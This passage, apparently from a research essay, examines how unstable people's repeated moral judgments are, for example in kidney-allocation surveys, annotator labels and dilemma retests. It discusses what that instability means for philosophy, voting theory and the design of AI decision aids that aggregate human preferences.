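Apart from the participants themselves, the public survey was the best source for predicting the group's answers, but it was the worst for predicting individuals' answers. The combined simulation predicted individuals much better but was less accurate about the group. One reason is that a model that always gives its best guess leaves out much of the variety in real answers. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing B, predicting B every time is the most accurate way to predict individuals, but it puts the group's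 support for B at 100%. On questions with ordered answers, the combined simulation's answers had 87% of the spread of the real ones.

The first row also shows how stable both individuals and the group were. About 21% of answers changed in two weeks, but the group's totals moved by only 2 points on average. If 21% of 1,052 people switched at random between two options, we would expect the totals to move by about 1 point, and somewhat more on questions with more options. Most of the changes must therefore have cancelled out. This is good evidence about individuals and the group from the same set of questions, but those questions mix moral attitudes with political opinions and personal facts, and the comparison does not give separate figures for the moral ones.

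Since the group's answers barely moved, human inconsistency cannot explain a 10-point error in predicting them. The vaccine question in Toubia and colleagues' Twin-2K-500 is a clearer example, because 45.1% of people refused the vaccine the first time they were asked and 44.8% the second time, but only 4% of their digital twins refused it. Even when people's inconsistency sets a low ceiling on how accurately AI can predict individual answers, the ceiling for predicting their combined answer may be close to 100%.

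Some projects test only predictions about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that simulated answers to opinion surveys differed from real ones by about 6 points on average, and that the simulation got the direction right for 84.3% of the differences between groups. These results could help someone forecast a poll, but they do not show whether the system could predict an individual European's answers.

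Researchers can also make predictions of individuals look better or worse by choosing what to correlate. *Psychometric Comparability*, a 2026 reanalysis of Twin-2K-500, separates correlations across people on one question from correlations across one person's answers to many questions. The second kind can be high because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others. In money-sharing games, for example, Park and colleagues found that interview simulations had a correlation of 0.48 with people's choices across games, but only 0.11 across people within each game. The simulations predicted some of the differences between games but very little of how generous each person would be compared with others.

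### Annotators who judge the same item twice

AI developers also pay people, called annotators, to label hateful posts or choose the better of two AI responses. Developers usually measure how often different annotators agree. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) says that, to its authors' knowledge, no earlier hate-speech study had checked annotators' consistency with themselves.

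Agreement between annotators cannot replace that check, because it doesn't show how consistent each annotator is. Suppose two annotators each give their usual label 95% of the time, but their usual labels differ on half of the posts. Each agrees with herself about 90% of the time, but they agree with each other only 50% of the time. Two people who label posts by tossing a coin also agree with each other 50% of the time, but each agrees with herself only 50% of the time. A separate model for each annotator could predict labels very well in the first case, but no better than chance in the second.

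In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six annotators decided whether 200 items from TikTok were anti-immigrant. Agreement between pairs of annotators, measured by kappa, averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.32 to 0.74. One annotator applied the label to 34–37% of items across two phases of the study, compared with 16–29% for the others, which looks like a lasting difference in standards. The same people would have to label the same items again to show how much of the remaining disagreement came from individuals wavering.

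*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did repeat the question, in a small study of AI responses. Ten people chose between pairs of responses and saw the same pairs three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If these are treated as two-way choices, the formula above gives a retest ceiling between 68% and 80%. With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points.

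People were less consistent when they had originally called a response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better". This raises the accuracy a model could be expected to reach, but a model can then score well without predicting any close judgments. As with the kidney pairs, the easy comparisons may reveal less about how a person weighs competing considerations.

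*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports systematic inconsistencies in two existing collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, which include both safety-related and ordinary questions. The researchers matched similar items that the same annotator had rated and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. But an annotator may have had a good reason to rate two similar items differently, so these counts could overstate inconsistency and make the ceiling on AI prediction accuracy look too low.

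Even retesting people on identical items can give a misleading ceiling for AI predictions if they learn between the two occasions. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in the same texts before and after the main labelling task. Someone who had become better at recognising these attempts would disagree with her earlier labels, but she might repeat her later ones very consistently. Researchers would have to retest her after the learning had levelled off to find out how well a model could predict her present judgments.

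## Which answer should count when answers change

When an annotator has become better at recognising attempts at social influence, her later labels deserve more trust than her earlier ones. When moral judgments change, there is seldom such a clear reason to prefer one answer. The participant who gave the kidney to Patient B one Monday and to Patient A the next had learned nothing new about either patient, and there is no known correct answer to compare with hers.

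### The argument from instability

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that a change like this is a reason to distrust both judgments. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Both answers express what she judged at the time.
2. The two judgments are incompatible, so at most one of them is correct.
3. She had no reason to change, and nothing else shows which judgment is correct.
4. Someone who cannot tell which of two incompatible judgments is correct should not trust either.

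The fourth premise comes from a debate about disagreement between people. Suppose two equally capable doctors study the same case and reach opposite conclusions. Many philosophers think neither doctor should remain confident. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that a person who changes her answer without a reason is in the same position, because she disagrees with herself. She can't dismiss her earlier self as less competent unless she knows that something such as exhaustion distorted one of the judgments.

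The argument is a problem for any method that treats judgments about cases as evidence. The best known is reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A philosopher starts with her judgments about cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems less plausible until the two agree. If she judges that the surgeon in Transplant must not kill his patient, she has a reason to reject the principle that we should always save the most lives. If she had judged the case a week earlier and reached the opposite verdict, she might have kept the principle.

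John Rawls, who named the method, addressed this problem as early as 1951. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, he admits only judgments that competent people make consistently at different times, which rules out deciding similar cases "one way one day, and another the next". He also excludes hypothetical cases and judgments the person feels unsure about. None of the kidney choices or sacrificial dilemmas would qualify by these standards, so a defender of Rawls can say that he never counted unstable survey answers as evidence.

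This defence has drawbacks. A philosopher cannot tell when she makes a judgment whether she would repeat it, so to apply the rule she has to judge the same cases again later. The judgments that pass will also tend to be about easy cases, on which rival theories agree. Utilitarians and their critics both condemn killing at random, but they disagree about hard cases like Transplant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz also objects that it seems self-defeating to try to describe someone's moral sense while ignoring the judgments she is unsure of.

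Defenders also point out that reflective equilibrium can take account of psychology. If a philosopher learns that people judge a case more harshly after reading a certain other case, she can correct for it. But she can do this only when she knows which way an influence pushes her, so she can't correct for wavering that has no known cause.

The argument also applies outside moral theory. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine bioethicists deciding which of many COVID-19 patients should get the only ventilator. If they would probably choose someone else a few days later, it is hard to see what justifies today's choice. Intuitionists, who hold that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument, face a similar difficulty. They often say that the process behind such judgments can be reliable even if nobody can explain why, but a process that gives opposite answers to the same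 question is not reliable.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that the answers contain measurement error. This denies the first premise, that both answers express her judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that people may judge real cases steadily but read imaginary ones carelessly. If so, people's moral judgments could still be reliable, but the surveys would not be, and a researcher or AI developer has only the survey answers to work with.

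On three other replies, the second premise is false because the judgments are compatible. If she is indifferent between the patients, she may just be breaking a tie each time. If giving it to A and giving it to B are both permissible, she can consistently pick A one week and B the next. Or her values may not allow a precise ranking. She may care about years of life and about dependents without any exact number of years being equal to one dependent.

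Indifference and imprecise values look the same in a single choice, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Suppose someone is torn between two patients, and is then told that Patient A would gain an extra month of life. If she was indifferent before, she should now choose A. If she is still torn, she considers the patients neither equal nor ranked. The kidney studies did not vary their repeated pairs in this way, but they found that people wavered most when their fitted scores for the two patients were close, which is consistent with all three replies.

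These replies do not cover every reversal. Someone who says that the man in Gas definitely should push the switch, and a week later that he definitely should not, has contradicted herself. A rating one point from the midpoint is less clear, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that it may mean the person is undecided. Kidney surveys can't separate firm judgments from indecision, because participants must choose one patient. Researchers could also ask whether it would be wrong to give the kidney to the other patient. A participant who says no both times has not contradicted herself. But then her choice of patient A is no evidence that A *should* get the kidney, so these replies defend her consistency by giving up her answer as evidence.

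Another reply also denies the second premise. On some views, moral judgments express attitudes such as approval rather than report facts, so neither of her judgments is correct or incorrect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong anticipate this reply by using "correct" in a sense that quasi-realists can also accept. Quasi-realists think that moral judgments express attitudes but can still properly be called true or false. The argument as stated does not work against someone who rejects even that sense of "correct". The practical problem remains, because a hospital cannot act on both her approval and her disapproval of the same decision.

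Philosophers who approve of revising moral judgments for good reasons would deny the third premise, that she had no reason to change her answer. But in the dilemma retests, few changes seemed to follow from reasons.

The fourth premise, about trust, is the most doubtful. A source that sometimes contradicts itself can still be right most of the time. Suppose 14% of people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question on two occasions, and one answer is correct. Each of these people was wrong exactly once, so their errors make up 7% of all answers. The other 93% could all be correct, but the 86% of people who gave the same answer twice could also have been wrong both times. Instability therefore puts an upper limit on how reliable people can be, but their actual reliability could be much lower.

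Whether 93% would be good enough depends on the stakes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that judgments about life and death need to be highly reliable, though they admit that nobody knows how reliable is enough. The 93% is also an average, which makes it a poor guide to the cases that matter most. Reversals hardly limit reliability on an easy kidney pair, but if a participant picks each option in a pair about half of the time, she cannot be right about that pair more than about half of the time.

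Leaving hard cases to experts may not produce steadier answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. The study tested changes in presentation rather than simple repetition of the same question, so it is only indirect evidence about how often philosophers reverse themselves.

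### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in a person's moral judgments and ignore arbitrary ones. They count a change as legitimate if, for example, the person has adopted new values or her judgment has developed through experience and reflection, and as arbitrary if it comes from something like tiredness, a lapse of attention or a cognitive bias.

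Choices alone cannot show why a person's answers changed. The participants in the kidney study who came to rely on fewer features may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have discovered what mattered to them, which would favor their later answers.

Even knowing why someone's answer changed would not always show which answer should count. Suppose someone reads a false news story about a hospital waiting list and, for that bad reason, starts favouring the patients who have waited longest. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of the research posted on an online forum, calls judgments reliable if they respond only to factors that we endorse as morally relevant. By that standard, she should ask whether she would stand by the change if she knew what had caused it. The review notes that calling a factor irrelevant is itself a moral claim,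 so two people could agree on what caused a change and still disagree about whether it was legitimate.

Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Stated reasons are weak evidence of why people changed their answers, but better evidence of which considerations they accept now, and that may be what a developer most needs to know.

### Five answers from one person

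Suppose a participant sees the same two patients in five sessions and answers A, A, B, A, B. Which answer should count?

| Answer that counts | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | Later answers reflect boredom or the influence of the survey |
| Latest | B | She has changed her mind for good |
| Most frequent | A | She has a settled view but sometimes departs from it |
| Average | 60% A, 40% B | She is torn, and a graded result is useful |
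| Endorsed after reflection | Unknown until she reflects | She can weigh the reasons on both sides |

We cannot tell from the sequence which of these situations she is in. Suppose she favours A throughout and gives her usual answer 86.4% of the time, the average stability on the 53 to 47 kidney pair. The chance of this exact sequence is then 0.864³ × 0.136², or 1.2%. If she is evenly torn, it is ½⁵, or 3.1%. If her view changed from A to B somewhere between the first and last answers, with each of the four gaps equally likely, and she still departed from her current view 13.6% of the time, it is 4.4%. These chances are too close to rule out any of the three. A lasting change fits slightly better than being torn, but anyone who thought beforehand that lasting changes were half as common as being torn would conclude that she is more likely to be torn.

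Giving priority to the first answer loosely resembles one position in the debate about reflective equilibrium. Some philosophers give a person's initial judgments a weak presumption in their favour, because these judgments tie her principles to something other than the principles themselves. Others allow a complete change of outlook, like a religious conversion. But "initial" in that debate means before theorising, while the first answer in a survey may be a guess by someone new to the question.

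People often treat the latest answer as decisive when someone decides about her own life. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who consented on Monday and refuses on Tuesday, even if the refusal is a mistake, because the patient has authority over her own body. A survey participant has no such authority over who gets a kidney, so treating her latest answer as the better one requires another reason.

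Averaging works well for fitted weights, since a model can give a dependent a weight halfway between two estimates. It works badly for a single kidney, which can't be divided 60 to 40. A hospital could hold a lottery with those odds, but she may think one patient deserves the kidney, and a lottery would ignore that. Another option is to give older answers less weight. If each answer counts half as much as the one after it, B wins with 65% of the total weight. If each counts 90% as much, A wins. The result switches at about 77%, and her five answers give no reason to choose one figure over another.

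Reflection is the only method that takes a participant's reasons into account. Rawls wanted people to be well informed, calm and without a personal stake in the result when they judge. A participant who met these conditions could also conclude that the patients have equally good claims, which none of the other methods would reveal in a survey that forces a choice. But reflection may not produce a final answer. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* says that new considerations may lead people to revise the result, and Rawls accepted that the course of someone's reflection could affect her conclusion. Asking a participant to reflect is still the best option when there is time, mainly because it can reveal a reason for preferring one answer. It would be slow for the dozens of close choices in a typical survey, where her most frequent answer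 is a reasonable substitute if there is no sign of a lasting change.

### Whether a stable majority is likely to be right

Choosing a person's most frequent answer treats each of her five answers as a vote. Does the result have more authority if the votes come from many people instead?

The Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785, says that it can. It applies when a group decides between two options by majority vote and one option is correct, whatever the group thinks. Each voter must have the same chance of choosing correctly, and it must be above one half. Whether one voter is right must also be independent of whether the others are. The theorem then says that a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. (The group must have an odd number of members to avoid ties.)

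Suppose each of three voters is independently right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, already more often than any single voter.

The weak point of jury theorems is the assumption that voters' errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but does not make errors independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and surroundings. In a kidney survey, for example, everyone reads the same description. If it makes a patient's drinking seem more relevant than it is, most people will err in the same direction.

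In the last column of this table, voters are still right 60% of the time on average, but their accuracy varies with the evidence they share. In three quarters of decisions, that evidence is helpful and each voter has a 70% chance of being right. In the remaining quarter, it is misleading and that chance falls to 30%.

| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
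|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 5 | 68% | 67% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

Larger groups still do better, but no group can be right more than 75% of the time, because nearly every large majority will be wrong when the evidence misleads. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this is the normal situation. Across all decisions, voters may well be right more often than not, but their errors are linked by whatever they share. Among decisions with the same shared evidence, their errors may be independent, but some kinds of evidence will mislead most voters. Condorcet's two assumptions about voters are therefore almost never both justified.

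Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the assumption that voters always do better than chance with a weaker one. Voters' chance of being right must be above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. In the example, their chance of being right is 70% three times as often as it is 30%, so the condition holds. Under this assumption, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones but not infallible.

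The example also shows why a stable majority can be wrong. When the evidence is misleading, a group of 101 voters will choose the wrong option almost every time it votes. Asking the group again would not reveal the mistake unless the evidence had changed.

A close vote also cannot show that the voters are competent. On the most evenly divided kidney pair, Patient A received 52.9% of the answers, so participants were right 52.9% of the time if A is the correct choice and 47.1% if B is. To conclude from the vote that A is the better choice, we would already need to know that people do better than chance on this pair. Dietrich and Spiekermann answer a similar worry by saying that people who discover they are usually wrong can reverse their answers. That may help with weather forecasts, which people can check, but nobody can check later which patient should have had the kidney.

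Some critics think the theorem does not apply to political or moral choices because there is no truth for voters to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann say this depends partly on the question. Asking which option is *better* seems to call for a correct answer, while asking which one people *prefer* does not. The kidney surveys ask who should get the organ, but whether that question has a correct answer still depends on the dispute about moral facts.

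A more modest version of the theorem avoids that dispute. The correct answer could be the option most people would favour if they knew their own minds, and each vote a fallible report of one person's view. A large vote would then be good evidence of public opinion even if individuals wavered, as long as nothing, such as a confusing question, biased them all in the same direction. The result would describe only people with a settled view, and the dispute over opinion polls showed that some who answer may not have one.

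### Fair decisions and individual judgment

Majority decisions may have authority even if the majority is no more likely than anyone else to be right. Suppose a transplant doctor favours Patient B, but the public votes for a policy that favours Patient A. If the majority is probably right, she has a reason to doubt her own judgment. Philosophers call this epistemic authority, and it is the only kind the jury theorem can support. If the vote was simply a fair way to settle a disagreement, it has procedural authority, which gives her a reason to follow the policy even if she still thinks it is mistaken.

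These two kinds of authority can require different voting rules. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that more competent voters should generally have more weight if the aim is to be right. Treating people as equals requires counting everyone's vote the same. People who give the same answer when asked again are not necessarily competent, so giving them more weight might serve neither aim.

The democratic case for combining people's judgments starts from their need to share one policy. If a hospital used one person's rule for one patient and another person's for the next, it would treat similar patients differently. People disagree about the right rule, often after careful thought, and none of them has a special claim to decide who gets a public resource. Majority voting gives each of them an equal say. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters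 alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. People can also accept a result they dislike, because they had the same chance as everyone else to influence it and can try again later. This argument does not require a fact about which patient deserves a kidney, or stable answers from anyone. But if random wavering could easily have reversed the result, the result is weak evidence of what the public wants.

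One reason to respect individual views is that people have to answer for what they do. A doctor who recommends a patient is responsible for that recommendation, and a tool that replaced her judgment with the public's would not help her act on her own. Combining views also discards the reasons behind them. If half of the public cares only about dependents and the other half only about waiting time, the average weights describe a compromise that everybody might reject. A careful dissent counts for no more than a thoughtless click, and people who are always in the minority may never get their way, however steady their views. Equal votes do little for someone whose basic interests the majority ignores, which is why democracies also protect individual rights.

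Instability also weakens an individual's claim to have her judgment followed. A doctor cannot reasonably insist that a decision aid follow her choice between two patients if she would probably choose the other one next week. She has a stronger complaint if it overrides a judgment she has made repeatedly and can defend.

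## Building AI systems from unstable moral judgments

Developers who want a decision aid to follow a doctor's settled judgments need to know which of her judgments are settled and whether her priorities change over the years she uses it. A hospital that wants one allocation policy for everyone instead needs a stable group judgment from people who resemble those the policy will affect.

Boerstler and colleagues say pooling people's answers can smooth out individual instability, but warn that it may not suit tools meant to reflect one person's views. Two early systems show what pooling does and doesn't remove.

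### Voting with models of people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed a system for a driverless car that cannot avoid killing someone. It has four steps:

1. Collect choices. The researchers used 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website, or about 14 each.
2. Fit a separate set of weights to each person's choices.
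3. Average everyone's weights into a single model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the averaged model to work out how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

The second step resembles the Bradley-Terry model, but with a bell curve. The model assumes that a person's view of each outcome varies around a usual score with a variance of ½, so the difference between two outcomes has a variance of 1. This gives

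chance of choosing A over B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A lead of 0.2 means that the person chooses A 58% of the time, and a lead of 1 means 84%.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the last step doesn't require counting votes. Under this model, the option with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. They also prove a property they call stability, which means that the winner among many options still wins if some of the others are removed. This property doesn't concern whether the voters would give the same answers again.

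Individual noise enters when the researchers fit the weights. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that the individual models are inaccurate because there are so few answers per person. If the errors are independent, averaging 1.3 million models makes the typical error more than 1,000 times smaller. Noothigattu and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Conitzer and others that individual moral mistakes might cancel out in this way, making the system morally better than any one person. As with group shares, averaging does not remove errors that people have in common.

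Noise also affects how much each person counts when fitted weights are averaged. If someone's judgments vary twice as much from day to day, her fitted weights will be about half as large, and she will have about half as much influence on the average. Suppose two voters score outcome A 0.2 above outcome B, and a third scores B 1.0 above A. Two of the three usually choose A, but the average score favours B by 0.2. The third voter may feel more strongly than the others or may only be more consistent, and the fitted weights would be the same either way.

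This could make a system unfair to whole groups. In Park and colleagues' retest, the poorest and least educated people changed their survey answers the most. If their moral judgments are also less steady, averaging fitted weights would give them less say. Developers could first rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size, as Boerstler and colleagues did when comparing participants. But then the weights of someone who answered at random would count as much as weights that reflect someone's convictions.

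### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets may tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public judgments to break these ties.

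They first asked 100 people which features of patients ought to matter, and chose the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They then made up eight patients, each aged 30 or 70, who had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and who had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Another 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs. From the pooled answers, the researchers estimated a Bradley-Terry score for each patient, written so that

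chance of choosing i over j = score of i / (score of i + score of j)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with skin cancer scored 0.236, and the 70-year-old who drank often and had skin cancer scored 0.003. The algorithm uses these scores only to choose among the sets of swaps that allow the most transplants, and it picks the set with the highest total score.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match whether or not the scores were used. When they were used, the top-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. The matches hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993, in the same order. This suggests that the sizes of the gaps between scores make little difference when the scores only break ties, although Noothigattu and colleagues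 had correctly objected that choosing young patients over old ones 90% of the time does not make a young patient nine times as valuable.

It also means that noise can shrink the differences between scores without doing much harm, as long as the ranking survives. The fitted scores imply that people would split about 60 to 40 on the closest neighbours in the ranking. If the 289 participants were as unsteady as those who chose between Patients A and B, random wavering would typically move such a split by 2 points. A retest would therefore probably produce the same ranking unless many people's views shifted together. (A second set of scores in the paper seems to rank some patients differently, but it fits its own formula only if the rows are mislabelled.)

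Pooling people's answers into a single set of scores creates a different problem. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) observes that an algorithm using these scores will always save the higher-scoring of two otherwise interchangeable patients. Even if the public splits 60 to 40 over which kind of patient to save, the algorithm will choose the kind the majority prefers every time.

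Whether that is unfair to anyone who answered depends on what caused the split. If 60% of people always favour the first patient and 40% always favour the second, a large minority never gets its way. But it may be that everyone is torn and chooses the first patient 60% of the time, so no such minority exists. The pooled scores would be the same in both cases, and Freedman and colleagues asked about each pair only once, so their data cannot show which is true.

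### When averaging overrides a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) found in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that when a system averages people's preferences, a minority that really does disagree wins less than its proportionate share of disputes. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. The result is worse if people misreport their preferences to gain influence. Whenever there is an equilibrium, in which no one could gain by changing their own report, the majority wins every dispute.

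A calculation with two groups shows how the shortfall arises. Each group agrees internally, and its weights can be drawn as an arrow whose direction shows its priorities. Averaging everyone's weights gives an arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. If the differences between patients are equally likely to point in any direction, the share of disputes between the groups that the minority wins equals the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. The table applies this to a minority of 30%.

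| Pairs on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins if both groups are equally steady | Disputes it wins if noise halves its weights |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 28% | 16% |
| 67% | 21% | 10% |
| 83% | 13% | 5% |

The last column shows how instability can make the problem worse. A minority whose members waver more loses more influence than it would from its size alone, even if its priorities are clear on average.

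One remedy is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's model. A 30% minority would then win about 30% of disputes in the long run, but every decision would depend on one person's noisy weights. Another remedy is to use the median of each weight, which gives people less reason to exaggerate. It would not help the minority in this example, because the median would be the majority's weight.

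*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* considers voting rules that share influence over a series of decisions, so a group that loses several times can have more say later. The paper tests its rules on the Moral Machine data, but because individual models are so inaccurate, it fits one model per country and lets the countries vote. This reduces noise but hides minorities within each country. Sharing influence over time also makes more sense for choosing among policies than among patients, since two similar patients could get different treatment depending on who had lost the previous vote.

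All of these rules assume that the same people are in the minority from one decision to the next. If 40% of people choose Patient B each week, but a different 40% each time, a rule that compensates the minority is correcting for random variation. Developers would need to ask at least some people more than once to find out whether the minority stays the same.

### Hard cases and the choice of questions

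Boerstler and colleagues warned that the least stable answers are also the most informative, so a developer who avoids instability by using only questions that people answer consistently would lose useful information.

In the Bradley-Terry model, for a given difference in the patients' features, a person's answer is most informative about her weights when it is least predictable. If she chooses Patient A with probability p, the information in her answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the answer's variance. This is 0.25 for an evenly balanced pair and about 0.01 for a pair on which she picks the same patient 99% of the time. One answer on the balanced pair is therefore as informative as about 25 answers on the other, even though it predicts her next answer on the same pair no better than a coin toss.

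In active learning, an algorithm updates its model of a person after each answer and picks the next question predicted to be most informative, so that the person has to answer fewer questions. In their paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people in each condition to test whether the method still works when judgments are unstable. They compared choosing questions at random with two other ways of choosing them.

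The simpler method picks the pair closest to the current model's tipping point. The other, Bayesian method considers many sets of weights that fit the answers so far, and picks the question on which they disagree most. It measures this as

information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of each prediction

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible. For one pair of options, both sets predict a 50% chance that a person will choose A. For another pair, the first set predicts a 90% chance and the second predicts 10%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases. But the person's answer to the first pair gives no information about which set of weights is right, while an answer to the second gives about 0.53 bits. The Bayesian method can therefore avoid some questions where the person is about equally likely to choose either option, whichever set of weights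 is right.

This probably explains why the Bayesian method performed well under one kind of noise in the simulations. When people had fixed weights but gave noisy answers on close pairs, it beat random questions even at high noise levels, while the simpler method lost its advantage as noise increased. When the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, neither method beat random questions at nearly every noise level.

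Lasting changes caused more serious problems. The researchers had each artificial person change her weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. She either began to consider only her most important feature or switched to an unrelated set of priorities. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and overtook random questions within 20 answers. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit priorities that the person no longer had.

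Active learning also lost much of its advantage when people made decisions in a way the model could not represent, for example with if-then rules. That is a realistic worry, since 10 of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney patients used cut-offs or other non-linear rules. A model that counts a patient's dependents will misrepresent someone who cares only whether the patient has any, and may treat her as inconsistent even when she follows her own rule perfectly.

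The simulations used no human answers, so they don't show how often these problems occur in practice. They do suggest choosing some questions at random throughout the survey instead of letting the algorithm choose them all. Answers to the random questions are also a fairer test of the model. If the algorithm picks mostly close calls, a person will seem less consistent than she is across the full range of patients, and two people who answered different questions will be hard to compare.

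### Remedies and what they assume

Boerstler and colleagues, and Keswani and colleagues in a later kidney study, suggested several ways to deal with instability but tested none of them on their participants. Each remedy assumes a particular reason why people's answers change, and that reason can rarely be identified from their choices alone.

**Repeating questions** helps if a person has a usual answer but sometimes gives another. If she gives her usual answer 86.4% of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of five answers will match it 98% of the time. If she gives it only 60% of the time, the majority will match it just 68% of the time. Repetition therefore helps least with the people and pairs whose answers are least stable. Boerstler and colleagues think single-session surveys are adequate when choices are clear or when 80–90% stability is good enough, but they recommend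 repetition for difficult questions with serious consequences.

**Modelling indecision** means allowing for a third outcome between A and B. Boerstler and colleagues cite work by McElfresh and others on this approach. The simplest version sets a minimum difference in score. If a person scores Patient A at 24 and Patient B at 26, and the minimum is 3, the system reports that she has no clear preference. A decision aid could then leave the choice to her, and a policy could use another criterion, such as waiting time. But a small difference may also mean that the model has too little data or omits something she cares about. Asking people directly whether they can decide would help, although some would say they can't just to avoid thinking about it. Handing close cases to a person would at least fit what participants say they want. In the interviews, 13 of the 20 thought AI could be useful in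 kidney allocation, but 17 wanted developers to use it cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

**Noise-robust training** treats some answers as accidental. If everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer with probability e, a developer can recover the share of people who usually favour an option:

usual share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

In an earlier example, 60% of people usually favoured Patient B, but a 14% error rate reduced B's observed share to 57.2%. The formula correctly gives (0.572 − 0.14)/0.72 = 0.6. But it assumes that errors are equally common on every question, and the kidney studies found far more errors on contested pairs than on easy ones. If the developer applied the same 14% to an easy pair on which 99% of people agree, the estimated share would be 118%. A better method would let the error rate depend on how close the choice is, but the developer would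 then need repeated answers to both contested and easy pairs.

**Weighting recent answers** more heavily is appropriate if people change their views permanently, but it discards information about everyone who has not changed. If each session counts half as much as the next, ten sessions provide only about as much information as three equally weighted ones, and the random error in a person's average is about 80% larger than with equal weighting. Developers could choose the weighting that best predicts a final session they have set aside. But if people had grown tired by then, the chosen weighting would be the one that best predicts tired answers.

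A related approach is to assume that people work out their views as they answer, and either give less weight to their first few answers or model how they learn. Keswani and colleagues note that existing methods do not distinguish between these kinds of change, although several of these kinds occur among people who answered the same kidney survey. Applying one method to everyone would help some participants but misrepresent others.

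**Asking for reasons** can reveal which rule a person is using and what she assumes about the patients. A developer might need many pairwise choices to discover that someone cares only whether a patient has dependents. If the person says so, the developer can build that rule into the model. The method relies on people knowing what influences them, and it is expensive. Keswani and colleagues paid each interviewee at least $20, so interviewing everyone in their larger kidney study would have cost more than $28,000 before anyone analysed the transcripts.

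**Showing people their inconsistencies** lets them decide which answer they stand by. Keswani and colleagues suggest it for people who weigh many features each time and still give conflicting answers. A participant might say that she misread a line or that the two patients have equal claims, but she might also pick an answer just to appear consistent. Researchers could check by showing her the same pair of patients some weeks later without reminding her of the discussion. If she wavers as much as before, the discussion did not settle her view.

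For a personal decision aid, it makes sense to repeat some questions first, then ask for reasons only where the answers conflict. This reserves interview time for the choices that need it. For a population policy, most of these remedies matter less than recruiting enough suitable people and checking that their combined answers stay stable over time.

### How to spend 1,000 answers

Suppose a research team can afford 1,000 answers to the choice between Patients A and B. Should it ask 1,000 people once or 200 people five times?

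If everyone has a stability of 86.4%, the variance of a single answer splits, as before, into random variation in each person's answers (W, 0.1175) and lasting differences between people (B, 0.1315). With N answers in total and m answers from each person, the variance of Patient A's estimated share is

(mB + W) / N

Asking each person more often increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. For a fixed number of answers, asking new people therefore always gives a better estimate of the group's share than asking the same people again, unless everyone has the same underlying view. The table also includes a mixed design in which 600 people answer once and 100 of them answer four more times. Its estimate of A's share uses only the first answers.

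| | 1,000 people once | 200 people five times | 600 people once, 100 of them four more times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of A's share | 1.6 points | 2.8 points | 2.0 points |
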